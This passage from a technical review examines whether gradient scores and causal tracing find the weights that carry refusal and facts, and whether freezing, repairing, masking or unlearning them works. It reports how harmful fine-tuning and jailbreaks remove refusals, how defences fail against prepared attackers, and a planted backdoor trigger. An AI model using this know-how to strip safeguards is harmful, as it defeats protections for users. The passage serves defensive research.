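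Next, they used an editing method called ROME to replace each fact with a false one by changing a single weight matrix. They repeated this at different layers and checked whether edits worked better where tracing had found the fact. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

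Those two figures need some care because ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible change at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four editing methods and five goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. On average, the choice of layer now explained only 58.5% of the variation, leaving much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The clearest link appeared when the edit had to restore the right answer on a noisy input, a task that closely copies the tracing procedure and has little practical use.

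Causal tracing directly measures the effect of restoring activations, without the approximations in gradient scores. More accurate scores would therefore not necessarily help researchers choose where to edit. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so, and that an edit in one layer can override information gathered in others.

These experiments covered short factual statements and two older models, so the results may not hold for refusal. They also compared whole layers, and a score that is useless for choosing a layer could still help choose weights within it.

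### Successful edits at random places

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives an example in which a successful edit does not confirm that the researcher has found the part of the model that controls the behaviour.

Wang and Veitch tested Alpaca-7B, a chat model with 1,024 attention heads, on questions that people often get wrong. They repeated an earlier method that used probes to find the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones, then added a fixed vector to each of those heads' outputs to make the model more truthful. They compared the result with edits to 16 random sets of 16 heads. Editing the selected heads worked much better, and editing the random ones often had no noticeable effect. By the usual standard, this is convincing evidence that truthfulness depends on the selected heads.

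They then replaced the fixed vectors with trained edits, searching for the small change at the chosen heads that best favoured true answers over false ones. At the 16 selected heads, this worked about as well as training the same weight matrices across all heads. But it often worked just as well at the random heads, which had done badly before because the fixed vector was a poor edit for them.

Wang and Veitch then trained edits at 24 randomly chosen heads, one head at a time. Five of these edits matched the unrestricted training, and none of the five heads had a high probe score. If the sample is representative, edits at about 200 of the model's heads would match it too, and truthfulness can't reasonably be said to be located in each of them.

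This result is less surprising given that each edit could use information from more than one head. The edit acted only through its chosen head, but its strength could depend on the outputs of all the heads in that layer. The comparison between selected and random heads is still fair, because both kinds of edit had this advantage.

The selected heads still had a small lead on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to give the true answer a higher probability than the false ones. The heads may be more closely related to what the model knows than to what it writes. Wang and Veitch caution that this result isn't firm evidence either.

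### How both results can hold

Eswar and colleagues found that the choice of rows mattered greatly, while Wang and Veitch found that random heads did as well as selected ones. The type of edit explains much of the difference. Zeroing can only remove what is already there, so the result depends on which rows the researcher removes, whereas a trained edit can create new behaviour in a place that previously had little to do with it. In the same model, Wang and Veitch found that selected heads beat random heads with fixed vectors but lost that advantage with trained edits.

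The results also concern different claims. Beating random rows shows that the selected rows matter for the edit, but not that they are the only rows that would work. Cutting either a radio's power cord or its speaker wire will silence it, while cutting a random piece of plastic won't. A successful cut therefore doesn't show that no other cut would work, or that the sound comes from that spot. Eswar and colleagues accept this limit and don't claim that their rows are necessary or unique.

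How much a researcher has to prove depends on the edit. Zeroing rows to make a model refuse only has to work with acceptable side effects, even if zeroing many other sets of rows would work too. Freezing weights works only if later training can't change the behaviour through other weights, so it is less likely to work if researchers find several separate places that control the same behaviour. For masked retraining, a random mask might do as well as a selected one, so the random-mask control should include the retraining.

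Studies from 2026 suggest that localization is more useful in some models than in others. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examines what determines whether five models write a plus or a minus sign in mathematical answers. In every model, late layers settled the sign along a single direction in the activations. Yet the same intervention at those layers steered the sign in 4% of cases in one model and 93% in another. The paper attributes the gap partly to other components that write the same information and to later layers that undo the change.

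*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used gradient scores, causal tracing and deletion to locate facts in two models that generate text by filling in masked words. The three methods largely agreed on the location. In LLaDA, the layers where tracing found the facts were also the best ones to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits also worked well in many other layers. Agreement between localization methods therefore doesn't guarantee that the location they identify is useful for editing.

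Some evidence is more favourable. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) corrected the failures of AI agents by training only the layers that a causal test picked out. On a Qwen model, this almost matched ordinary fine-tuning while training 3.3 million parameters instead of 15 million, and it did less damage to the model's existing abilities. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of choosing those layers from that of training fewer parameters. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) stored invented personal data in known weights and found that even simple gradient-based unlearning works well when it targets those weights.

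Finding the right parts may still not be enough to edit only the intended behaviour. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) describes tests in which integrated gradients located memorized text well. But the neurons that the localization methods selected also tended to matter for other memorized passages, so deleting them erased more than the target.

Trying a weak version of an intervention may be the most practical way to predict what the full version will do. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) tested this for steering, which changes activations rather than weights. The response to a small push was the best predictor of whether a full-strength intervention would change the target without disturbing related facts, while localization measured beforehand was a weak predictor. On three models, forecasts that used the small-push response scored between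 0.80 and 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A researcher could try something similar with weights by shrinking the selected ones by a few per cent, doing the same to a layer-matched random set, and comparing the effects on refusal and on harmless tasks.

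## Protecting or strengthening refusal through high-scoring weights

To protect a model's refusals without freezing its other abilities, a researcher needs to find weights that contribute to refusal and little else. Wei and colleagues looked for them by taking the weights that scored highest on refusals and excluding any that also scored among the highest on ordinary instructions.

The need for this subtraction became clear when Wei and colleagues removed all the weights that scored highest on refusals from Llama-2-7B-chat. The model's average accuracy on six ordinary tests fell from 0.58 to about 0.35, whether the weights were scored with SNIP or Wanda. Guessing would give about 0.38, since three of the tests offer two answers and three usually offer four. A model this damaged can hardly write any sentence, including a refusal. After the subtraction, the selected weights still mattered for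 refusal, and removing them left most of the model's general ability intact.

Wei and colleagues also removed the weights that scored lowest on refusals. This made the model slightly more resistant to attacks that manipulate how it picks its words. Accuracy hardly changed, whereas removing a random 10% of the weights pushed it below 0.5. The scores can therefore identify weights the model can do without, but a score for general importance might have done that just as well.

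### The freezing experiment

If a few weights matter so much for refusal, freezing them during later training looks like an obvious defence. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on ordinary instructions from a public collection called Alpaca, with different shares of the top-scoring weights frozen. They then measured how often the model failed to refuse 100 harmful requests:

| Share of weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
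|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 48% | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 67% | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

With two thirds of the weights frozen, training on 100 harmless examples still raised harmful compliance to 0.89, and the model complied with only five fewer requests than with nothing frozen. Freezing made a clear difference only when the model was trained on 10 examples, and that may be because a model with a third of its weights left to train learns more slowly. The experiment had no control that froze a random two thirds of the weights, which would have shown whether the scores contributed anything.

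Wei and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights, but later papers report that freezing works, some with better scores.

### Expected Safety Impact

SNIP predicts the effect of deleting a weight, which is the wrong question for someone who wants to know what fine-tuning will do to it. Qi and colleagues replaced the weight's value in the formula with an estimate of how far training is likely to move it. Their score, Expected Safety Impact (ESI), is

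|σ · ∂S/∂w|

where S is the average probability that a judge model considers the answers safe, and σ is a standard deviation computed from the finished model. A single weight has only one value there, so σ presumably describes the group of weights it belongs to. For a weight of 0.001 in a group with a spread of 0.02, ESI multiplies the gradient by 0.02 and SNIP by 0.001. This suits freezing, because training can move a tiny weight as easily as a large one. One drawback is that ESI averages the gradients before taking the absolute value, so opposite effects on different requests can cancel.

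Qi and colleagues compared the scores by adding random noise to equally small selections of weights. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test collection, that then succeeded:

| Model | No noise | Random weights | SNIP | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, chat version | 15.3 | 15.6 | 37.6 | 59.1 |
| Llama3-70B, chat version | 16.2 | 16.9 | 42.8 | 56.3 |
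| Qwen3-30B, chat version | 3.2 | 3.5 | 9.8 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, no safety training | 55.1 | 55.1 | 56.0 | 78.5 |

On the three chat models, both gradient scores clearly beat random selection. General damage to the models probably doesn't explain this, since a separate model judged the answers and gibberish should not count as a successful attack. ESI's lead over SNIP is less conclusive because the test added noise to the weights, which is closer to the kind of change ESI is meant to predict, while SNIP is meant to predict the effect of deleting them. The random weights also came from the whole model, so part of ESI's lead over random selection may come from choosing the right matrices. In most models, the weights with the highest ESI scores are concentrated in the middle layers, especially in the matrices that determine what information attention passes on. In Qwen3-30B, which sends each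 word through a few of many subnetworks, they are concentrated in the late layers.

Qi and colleagues then used ESI to teach refusal to models without safety training. They trained only the top 1% of weights for 100 steps. With one set of safety data, this lowered attack success on Llama3-8B from 41.2% to 7.4%. Training a random 1% lowered it to 34.8%, and ordinary LoRA lowered it to 26.9%. With a different dataset, they report 5.2% in one place and 9.1% in another for what appears to be the same experiment, but attack success with random selection is above 32% in both.

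The large gap does not mean that refusal resides in the selected weights. A high gradient means that a small change to a weight changes the safety score quickly, so training these weights should improve the score more in 100 steps than training others, wherever refusal ends up. The main comparison also counts only harmful answers, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect result.

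Behrouzi and colleagues select neurons with trained probes. To guard against over-refusal, they train on harmless requests paired with helpful answers as well as harmful requests paired with refusals. Their method gives each group of similar neurons a shared update, then merges the updates into the original weights, so the edited model runs no slower.

Selecting sensitive neurons may not be enough. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Neuronal Insights into LLM Attacks*, used a gradient method to find neurons that respond to attacks, and report that some of these neurons hinder safety training that updates them indiscriminately. Retraining neurons chosen for specific attacks raised the rate of safe answers above 90%.

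ESI also did well at preserving refusals. For this, Qi and colleagues trained only the 10% of weights with the lowest scores and froze the other 90%. After training on school mathematics, Llama3-8B's chat version gave these results:

| Weights trained | Maths accuracy | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 15.0% | 30.5% |
| Random 10% | 77.8% | 26.1% | 47.1% |
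| 10% chosen by RSN-Tune | 77.5% | 24.6% | 45.3% |
| Lowest 10% by ESI | 78.0% | 15.6% | 32.3% |

Across three models and three tasks, attack success rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points on HarmBench and by 1.7 to 2.0 on WildJailbreak. This is the best evidence so far for using a gradient score to choose which weights to freeze. All the edits trained the same number of weights, and the model learned mathematics equally well under each, so slower learning can't explain the result. The evidence still lacks a layer-matched control.

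RSN-Tune, the runner-up, comes from Zhao and colleagues' *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (2025). It is meant to separate safety neurons from the "foundation" neurons that a model uses for everything, so that training on a new task disturbs the safety neurons less. In Qi and colleagues' comparison, it barely beat random selection.

### Why the freezing studies disagree

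Freezing whole layers has also produced a favourable result. In *Safety Layers of Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) proposed freezing the block of middle layers that their SafeLayer method identifies. With those layers frozen, refusals largely survived fine-tuning on normal data or on non-malicious backdoor data, which teach a model to react to a hidden trigger.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tried the same idea with harmful training data. They fine-tuned six chat models on harmful requests and compliant answers until the models stopped refusing. To locate the damage, they copied the original model's complete internal state at one layer into the damaged model at every generation step. Refusals returned abruptly when the copied layer reached a certain depth, so they froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the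 fine-tuning.

| Study | What stayed frozen | Later training | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Up to 67% of weights | Up to 100 ordinary instructions | No freezing | Little protection |
| Li, Yao and colleagues | A block of middle layers | Normal or backdoor data | Full fine-tuning | Refusal largely kept |
| Qi and colleagues | 90% of weights | Three harmless tasks | Random weights | Refusal almost unchanged |
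| Lee and colleagues | 18 of 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B | 100 harmful examples | Equally many layers elsewhere | Refusal near zero |

With freezing, refusal on harmful requests in Llama-3.1-8B fell from at least 0.92 to between 0.00 and 0.01, the same as without freezing. Refusal in the other five models was at most 0.04. Lee and colleagues also froze the published middle-layer blocks of four models. Refusal dropped to between 0.00 and 0.19, and they could not distinguish the result in any of the four models from the result of freezing the same number of layers elsewhere.

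Differences in how much damage the training does explain a good part of the disagreement. With Qi and colleagues' random selection, attack success on HarmBench rose by about 11 points after the maths training, so their method had only a mild drift to prevent. Wei and colleagues' unprotected model complied with 94% of harmful requests after training, although its training data were also harmless.

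Freezing the right layers helps when the data contain only a few harmful examples. Llama's refusals survived ten of them but had collapsed by 25. When 5% of a dataset was harmful, refusal stayed between 0.74 and 0.92 and the model still learned its task. At 15%, refusal fell to between 0.08 and 0.14. A company whose customers accidentally upload a little harmful material could benefit from freezing layers, but an attacker could defeat it by adding more.

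At 100 examples, freezing the identified layers lowered the share of answers that a safety classifier labelled unsafe in all six models, while freezing other layers made almost no difference. Many answers gave a legal or ethical warning without a standard refusal. Counting only refusal phrases, as Wei and colleagues did, can miss this partial protection.

Lee and colleagues then looked for the damage in the models with frozen layers. In Llama, refusals had originally returned when they restored layer 15. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, refusals returned only when they restored layer 27 or 28. The attack still worked, but the damage was now in the upper layers. Even when only the top one or two layers could be trained, refusal fell to 0.13 or lower in four of the six models. The two OLMo models kept more of their refusal, at 0.33 to 0.96.

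### Repairing a model after harmful training

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can also leave the training alone and repair the result. Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, do this by transplanting numbers from a safer model:

1. Build the safer model by exaggerating the effect of safety training. If the training moved a LoRA weight from 0.20 to 0.30, the method might move it another half step, to 0.35.

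2. Select the safety-critical numbers in that model, which are the largest 20% after compression. This score uses no gradients.

3. Compare the selected numbers with those in the customer's model, layer by layer. Layers that differ more from the safer model are more likely to receive the transplant.

4. Overwrite the selected numbers in the chosen layers and keep the rest of the customer's training.

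The tests of NLSR used Llama3-8B fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of film-review classification, of which 1% to 30% were harmful. On average, NLSR reduced the share of unsafe answers to harmful requests from 61.1% to 22.8%, while accuracy on reviews went from 94.8% to 95.1%. SafeLoRA, which projects each layer's update onto directions derived from earlier safety training, left 53.1% of answers unsafe.

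After mathematics training with 5% harmful data, NLSR reduced unsafe answers from 53.2% to 15.4% and raised accuracy from 51.0% to 55.6%. The reduction in unsafe answers was much smaller, from 53.3% to 46.6%, when the original model had learned safety only by imitating good answers.

It is uncertain how much of this success comes from selecting the right weights. The transplanted weights come from a model made safer than the original, so even a poor selection might transfer some of that extra safety. Yi and colleagues mainly compare NLSR with other defences, but transplanting a random 20% would test the selection more directly. The two reported measures, harmfulness and task accuracy, would also not reveal a rise in over-refusal.

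Li and colleagues found that NLSR's selections can change almost completely with the safety data. The transplant can still work, because it needs only one effective selection, which doesn't have to be unique.

Lee and colleagues show that a repair can seem more effective than it is. They removed the two strongest directions from each matrix's fine-tuning update, which restored refusal to between 0.76 and 1.00 on four models, but their attack was short and changed only attention layers. On Llama-3.1-8B, the repair recovered 99% of the original refusals when the attack made three passes through the data, but 35% when it made eight. The repair failed against an attacker who knew about it.

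In the same study, a projection similar to SafeLoRA did better against ordinary attacks than shrinking the whole update by the same amount. Against attackers who had prepared for a repair, the two methods did equally well, so choosing particular directions no longer helped.

*SLDR* (2026) keeps the sign that SNIP discards. It scales each layer up and records whether refusals become more or less frequent. It uses the layers with the largest effects in each direction to decide where to repair a fine-tuned model, and applies the repair only under certain conditions.

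### Learning the mask instead of ranking weights

Any ranking of separate parts can miss interactions between them. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) avoids ranking by training a mask, a set of switches that turn each neuron or attention head on or off when the model runs. Training adjusts all the switches together so that the selected parts reproduce the safety behaviour and the remaining parts reproduce everything else. A penalty keeps the selection small. On/off switches have no useful gradient, so the method treats them as continuous when it computes gradients.

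Their clearest success was removing backdoors. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse any request that contained a trigger phrase, then used 100 examples to learn a mask. Switching off 0.42% of the neurons reduced the trigger's success rate from 100% to 0% on familiar data and 0.4% on new data. Accuracy fell from 72.5% to 72.0% in mathematics and from 68.8% to 67.2% on a broad knowledge test. But a backdoor planted by a short training run is easy to isolate, and ordinary refusal may not be concentrated in so few neurons.

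For refusal, Yu and colleagues report a small circuit that is both necessary and sufficient. Switching it off removed most refusals and lowered the knowledge score from 69.7% to 64.2%, a larger side effect than with the backdoor. The evidence that the circuit is sufficient is much weaker. When they kept only 0.32% of the attention heads and 1.38% of the neurons, no harmful request succeeded, but a network reduced that far might refuse everything or write nonsense, and either would count as safe. The two tests also used different circuits, since the one they switched off contained 3.03% of the heads.

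Yu and colleagues also used the circuit to preserve safety while training a model to be more helpful. The share of harmless answers fell from 95.0% to about 94.0%, compared with 89.3% for LoRA. According to the paper's abstract, they left the circuit out of the training, but according to its methods section they did the opposite, training the circuit and freezing everything else. Without a comparison to a random mask of the same size, it is also difficult to credit the circuit for the result.

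### Does safety have its own part of weight space?

Both subtraction and learned masks assume that something remains once general ability is removed. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested a version of this assumption for directions in weight space, each of which can combine many weights. For five models with one to seven billion weights, they subtracted the weights before safety training from the weights afterwards and extracted the strongest directions of the difference. Several defences treat these directions as a safety subspace.

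First, they fine-tuned the models on either mathematics or harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay in the supposed safety subspace. For comparison, they kept equally large parts along random directions. Keeping the part in the supposed safety subspace made the harmful training more harmful than keeping a random part did, but it also made the mathematics training more effective. Any training seems to have a strong effect along the directions in this subspace.

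Next, they mixed 20% harmful data into the mathematics training and removed the part of the update that lay in the safety subspace. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together, though harmfulness should have fallen faster if harm were concentrated in that subspace. Compared with removing random directions, this reduced mathematical ability more and harmfulness at about the same rate.

They also measured how much the strongest directions of different updates overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two random sets of 100 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would overlap by about 0.02. All the updates overlapped more than they would by chance. The greatest overlap was between mathematics and harmful training in ordinary chat models, and between mathematics and safety training in models trained specifically for safety. One would expect it to be between safety training and harmful training,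 since one undoes the other.

These results are evidence against defences that filter updates by their strongest safety directions. They don't rule out a mask like the one Wei and colleagues used, because Ponkshe and colleagues didn't test selecting individual weights. A small safety component could also lie outside the strongest directions.

Other evidence suggests that safety and general ability rely on many of the same parts of a model. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) found that the neurons behind safety and helpfulness overlap heavily, which could explain why safety training often makes models less helpful. Lee and colleagues trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in three models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.907 to 0.944 before the models' safety training and 0.946 to 0.976 after it. The models could therefore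 tell the requests apart before they learned to refuse, so anyone who looks for the weights behind refusal will also find some that support this earlier ability.

### Bad scores or a bad assumption

Some of these failures clearly come from the scores, so better scores can improve the selection of weights. The weights with the highest SNIP scores for refusal also supported general ability, because SNIP measures how sensitive refusal is to a weight, not whether the weight matters only for refusal. The subtraction partly corrected this. On the Qwen model without safety training, SNIP did little better than random, while ESI found weights that mattered.

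The freezing defence would probably have failed against harmful training even with a better score. Lee and colleagues chose their layers by restoring the model's internal states and observing the refusals return, so errors in gradient scores can't have misled them. The layers they found did influence refusal, but freezing them failed because training could remove refusals through other layers. Being able to restore refusal at certain layers therefore doesn't show that freezing those layers will protect it.

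Wei and colleagues' scores may have missed important weights, or training may have bypassed the right ones, and their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Qi and colleagues' success doesn't settle the matter either, because they left only a tenth of the weights trainable. Their result shows that some weights are fairly safe to change, which is a weaker claim than that a small region controls refusal. An informative next test would be to train only their lowest-scoring 10% of weights on harmful examples. If refusals disappeared as quickly as with a random 10%, the scores would be useful only against accidental damage.

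### Training several independent refusal mechanisms

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, train the model so that no single place controls refusal, instead of searching for such a place. "Fail-closed" describes a system that denies access when part of it breaks, like a door that stays locked in a power cut. They found that current chat models do the opposite. Blocking one direction in the activations disabled most refusals in the four models they examined, even though other directions also contribute to refusal.

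Their method first finds and blocks a direction that controls refusal. It then trains the model to refuse without that direction, finds the next one, blocks both and trains again, for up to ten rounds. During training, a penalty keeps answers to harmless requests close to those of the original model.

Across five models and six kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get around refusals), attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, compared with 2.1% to 11.1% for four other training defences. The difference from the best of these was not statistically significant. The trained models complied with 88.5% of harmless requests, compared with 70.5% to 77.8% for the other defences. However, Llama2-7B's compliance with harmless but alarming-sounding requests fell from 72% to 46%, and one type of attack still succeeded 21.5% of the time on Gemma2-9B.

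To check whether the mechanisms were independent, Coalson and Hong blocked all ten directions in Llama3-8B at once. Attack success rose only from 0% to 1%, compared with a rise to 97% in a version trained with just one direction blocked per round. That version had also learned several directions that could trigger refusal, but they depended on one another. The last five directions in the full method were almost inactive on harmful requests, so the model may have learned to refuse in some way that single directions don't capture.

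The main experiments test jailbreaks and blocked directions, but not further training. Fine-tuning can change all the refusal mechanisms together, even if a prompt cannot suppress them all at once. Gradient scores can also miss backup mechanisms, so a low score in a model that has them would be poor evidence that a weight is safe to change.

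## Removing knowledge through gradient-selected weights

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place, so anyone who gets past the refusals can still use it. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself. The surest way is to train a new model from scratch without the unwanted data, but this is too expensive for large models. Most methods therefore modify the finished model to approximate what retraining would have produced. SalUn, a method from Fan and colleagues, uses gradients to decide which weights may change.

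### How SalUn works

SalUn begins with the loss on the data that the model should forget, such as all photographs of airplanes. It computes the gradient of the average loss for every weight and turns the gradients into a mask:

m = 1 if |gradient| ≥ γ, and m = 0 otherwise

Fan and colleagues set the threshold γ at the median, so the mask keeps half of all weights. If four weights have gradients of 0.9, −0.4, 0.1 and −0.02, the first two are in the mask and the other two stay frozen. The update is then

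new weight = old weight + m · Δ

For an image classifier, training chooses the changes Δ that minimise

loss on the forget images with random wrong labels + α · loss on the remaining images with correct labels

To make an image classifier forget airplanes, SalUn trains it to label them as something else, such as frogs or trucks, while continuing to train it on the other images. For an image generator, SalUn trains the model to respond to the unwanted prompt as it would to a different one.

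This score is simpler than SNIP's because it ignores the size of the weight. As in the original SNIP method, gradients with opposite signs can cancel across examples. Unlike selective synaptic dampening, SalUn does not compare the forget data with the rest of the data when it selects weights, so a weight that matters for every image can enter the mask. Only the second term of the loss then protects what that weight does for the other images.

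Fan and colleagues argued that modern networks are partly modular, so updating mainly the influential weights should make forgetting more effective and reliable. They tested SalUn on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by making a classifier forget a random 10% of its training images. They compared the result with a retrained classifier on four measures: accuracy on the forgotten, remaining and new images, and the outcome of an attack that guesses whether an image was in the training data. SalUn differed from retraining by an average of 1.15 percentage points, compared with 7.15 for plain random labelling and 2.26 for the best of the other earlier methods.

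That comparison doesn't isolate the mask's effect because, as Fan and colleagues describe the methods, plain random labelling trains only on the forget images, whereas SalUn also trains on the rest. In a separate test, they compared SalUn's mask with a random one on an image generator that had to forget airplanes. With the random mask, some images were pure noise, and images of other classes looked worse. This is evidence that selecting weights by gradient helped preserve the generator's quality, although it comes from a small set of images.

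### The same update with a random mask

In July 2026, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues published a random-mask control for classifiers in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*. They made ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, forget one whole class at a time. They tested all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and ten of the hundred finer-grained classes in CIFAR-100, with three random seeds each. Every version started from the same trained network and used SalUn's loss, learning rate and number of training rounds, so only the mask differed.

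With each of the four masks they compared, accuracy on the forgotten class fell to 0%. To find out whether the network still held information about the class, Habbati and colleagues looked at the activations just before the output layer. They averaged these activations over five images of the forgotten class, then checked how many other images of that class were closer to this average than to the averages for other classes. This attack needs no further training. The table shows the share of images it recovered:

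| Weights that could change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Half with the largest gradients (SalUn) | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Random half | 93.9% | 26.7% |
| Half with the largest Fisher scores | 93.4% | 25.6% |
| All | 93.6% | 27.4% |
| *For comparison:* | | |
| Original network, before unlearning | 94.3% | 67.9% |
| Network retrained without the class | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| Untrained network | 25.5% | 22.4% |

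On CIFAR-10, the network no longer labeled airplanes as "airplane", but they remained almost as distinct in its activations as before. The choice of mask made no visible difference.

Habbati and colleagues used an equivalence test to compare the methods, because an ordinary significance test may fail to find a difference simply for lack of data. Their null hypothesis was that two methods differ by at least 5 percentage points in one direction or the other, and they counted the methods as equivalent only if the data ruled out both possibilities. They chose 5 points because recovery already varied by 3 to 4 points between runs with different seeds. On CIFAR-10, SalUn's mask and the random mask differed by 0.6 points on average, and the test ruled out a 5-point difference with p < 0.001. The other comparisons between masks gave the same result.

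However, the recovery figures for CIFAR-10 are all close to the original network's 94.3%. When an unlearning method removes so little, there is hardly any room to see whether one mask is better than another. SalUn's mask didn't make this loss function effective here, but a mask could still matter with a loss that removes more.

On CIFAR-100, recovery fell to about the retrained network's level with every mask. These results varied too much between the ten classes tested to show whether SalUn's mask and the random mask differed. Habbati and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about 40 classes.

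A linear probe of the network's activations gave clearer results. On both datasets, the probe's accuracy on the forgotten class differed by at most 0.6 points between masks. On CIFAR-10, it recognised 98.0% of the forgotten images after SalUn and 91.8% in a network retrained without the class. Features that a network learns from other classes, such as cats and trucks, are evidently enough to tell airplanes apart, so a successful probe alone doesn't prove that a trace of the forgotten images remains.

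### Why the mask mattered so little

Habbati and colleagues attribute the result to the concentration of gradients in the later layers. Before they applied any mask, the last two of ResNet-18's four main blocks and the output layer accounted for about 92% of the sum of squared gradients on CIFAR-10 and about 81% on CIFAR-100. All the masks therefore filtered an update that was already concentrated in the same layers. The gradients for the remaining images were distributed similarly, so the concentration is not specific to forgetting.

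The 92% figure is less striking given that those layers also contain about 94% of the network's weights. SalUn's mask did not favour them either, selecting 48% of the weights in the last block and about two thirds of those in the first two. A simpler explanation is that half of the network is more than enough to learn to mislabel one class. A random half contains over five million weights, spread across every layer.

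In a further experiment, Habbati and colleagues froze the last block and the output layer, leaving only a quarter of the weights trainable. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%, although training took somewhat longer. The network could meet the objective by changing early layers, which altered the activations reaching the frozen ones. Suppressing the label therefore didn't require changing the late layers.

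The location of the edited weights did affect what remained inside the network. On CIFAR-100, the five-image attack recovered 59.0% of images when only the early layers could change, compared with 25.5% after SalUn. But the linear probe did about equally well in both cases, because updates to the late layers had changed how the network represented the forgotten images without making them hard to separate from the rest. An auditor using only the five-image attack would have concluded that SalUn had removed the class as thoroughly as retraining.

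Masks for different classes, such as airplanes and cats, are quite different. Their average overlap on CIFAR-10 was 0.397, which means that two masks share about 57% of their weights. Two random halves of a network would share 50%, which is an overlap of one third. Habbati and colleagues nevertheless call the masks highly overlapping, as part of the argument that they are not specific to the class.

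A class's mask also overlapped with the masks of other classes no more than with a mask computed from the remaining images (0.395). This doesn't settle whether the masks are specific, because both figures are close to chance. A better test would compare masks from two separate samples of airplane photographs. Heavy overlap would show that the masks contain information about airplanes, while an overlap of only 0.4 would show that they are mostly noise. The nearest available comparison used the same images with scrambled labels and gave an overlap of 0.674, which suggests that the masks depend substantially on the images.

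The case against SalUn's mask therefore rests on the matched comparison of outcomes, which is strong evidence for the conditions tested. It covers one small image network, the removal of whole classes and, in the main comparison, masks that keep half of the weights. Habbati and colleagues also tried masks of 10%, 30% and 70% on three classes and found no consistent advantage for SalUn, but masks that keep few weights deserve a larger test. They did not study the removal of individual examples, image generators or language models, and they don't dispute Fan and colleagues' results for generators.

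### Where a language model looks up a fact

*WAGLE*, for example, applies the same idea to language models. *SIMU* (2025), which proposes another selective method, notes that much of the earlier work used models such as BERT, which fill in missing words, and that it was largely unknown whether the results carry over to models that write text from left to right.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested several ways of choosing which parts of a model to retrain. They used three models with seven to nine billion weights each and a dataset of 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football.

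Earlier research had suggested that when a model is asked which sport an athlete plays, early MLP layers look up the sport and add it to the model's internal representation of the name, and later components extract it to produce the answer. Guo and colleagues located the lookup layers with probes that predicted the sport from the activations after each layer. The probes' accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 7 in one model and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two, so the researchers selected the MLP layers in the corresponding range for each model.

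They compared this choice with attribution patching, which uses gradients, and with causal tracing, which restores activations directly. They also tried random parts, all MLP layers and the whole model. The lookup, gradient-based, tracing and random selections contained equal numbers of weights. The table shows accuracy after training the models to forget which athletes play basketball:

| Parts retrained | Forgotten facts, usual wording | Forgotten facts, multiple choice | Other athletes | General knowledge |
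|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Random | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

When weights were selected by gradient, the model never gave the forgotten answer to the usual question, but it picked that answer 76.7% of the time when the question was multiple choice. Retraining the whole model without selecting weights removed far more of the knowledge, although gradient-based selection did the least damage to facts about other athletes.

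This is probably because attribution patching scores parts of the model by their effect on the output, and the parts that extract the answer affect it most directly. When Guo and colleagues applied the method to a second collection of facts, it selected 60% of the weights in the extraction MLP layers but only 9% of those in the lookup layers. Retraining the extraction stage can block one route to a fact while leaving the fact accessible through other routes.

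This test may make the lookup layers look better than they are, for two reasons. The right answer for every forgotten athlete was "basketball", and guessing among four sports would give 25% accuracy, so the model's 11.0% suggests that it was avoiding that word. Guo and colleagues also tuned the training settings for causal tracing and reused them for attribution patching and for random parts, which may partly explain why retraining random parts failed so badly.

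A second task avoids the first problem. Guo and colleagues trained the models to name the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes chosen from all three sports. On multiple-choice questions, models with retrained lookup layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than the others.

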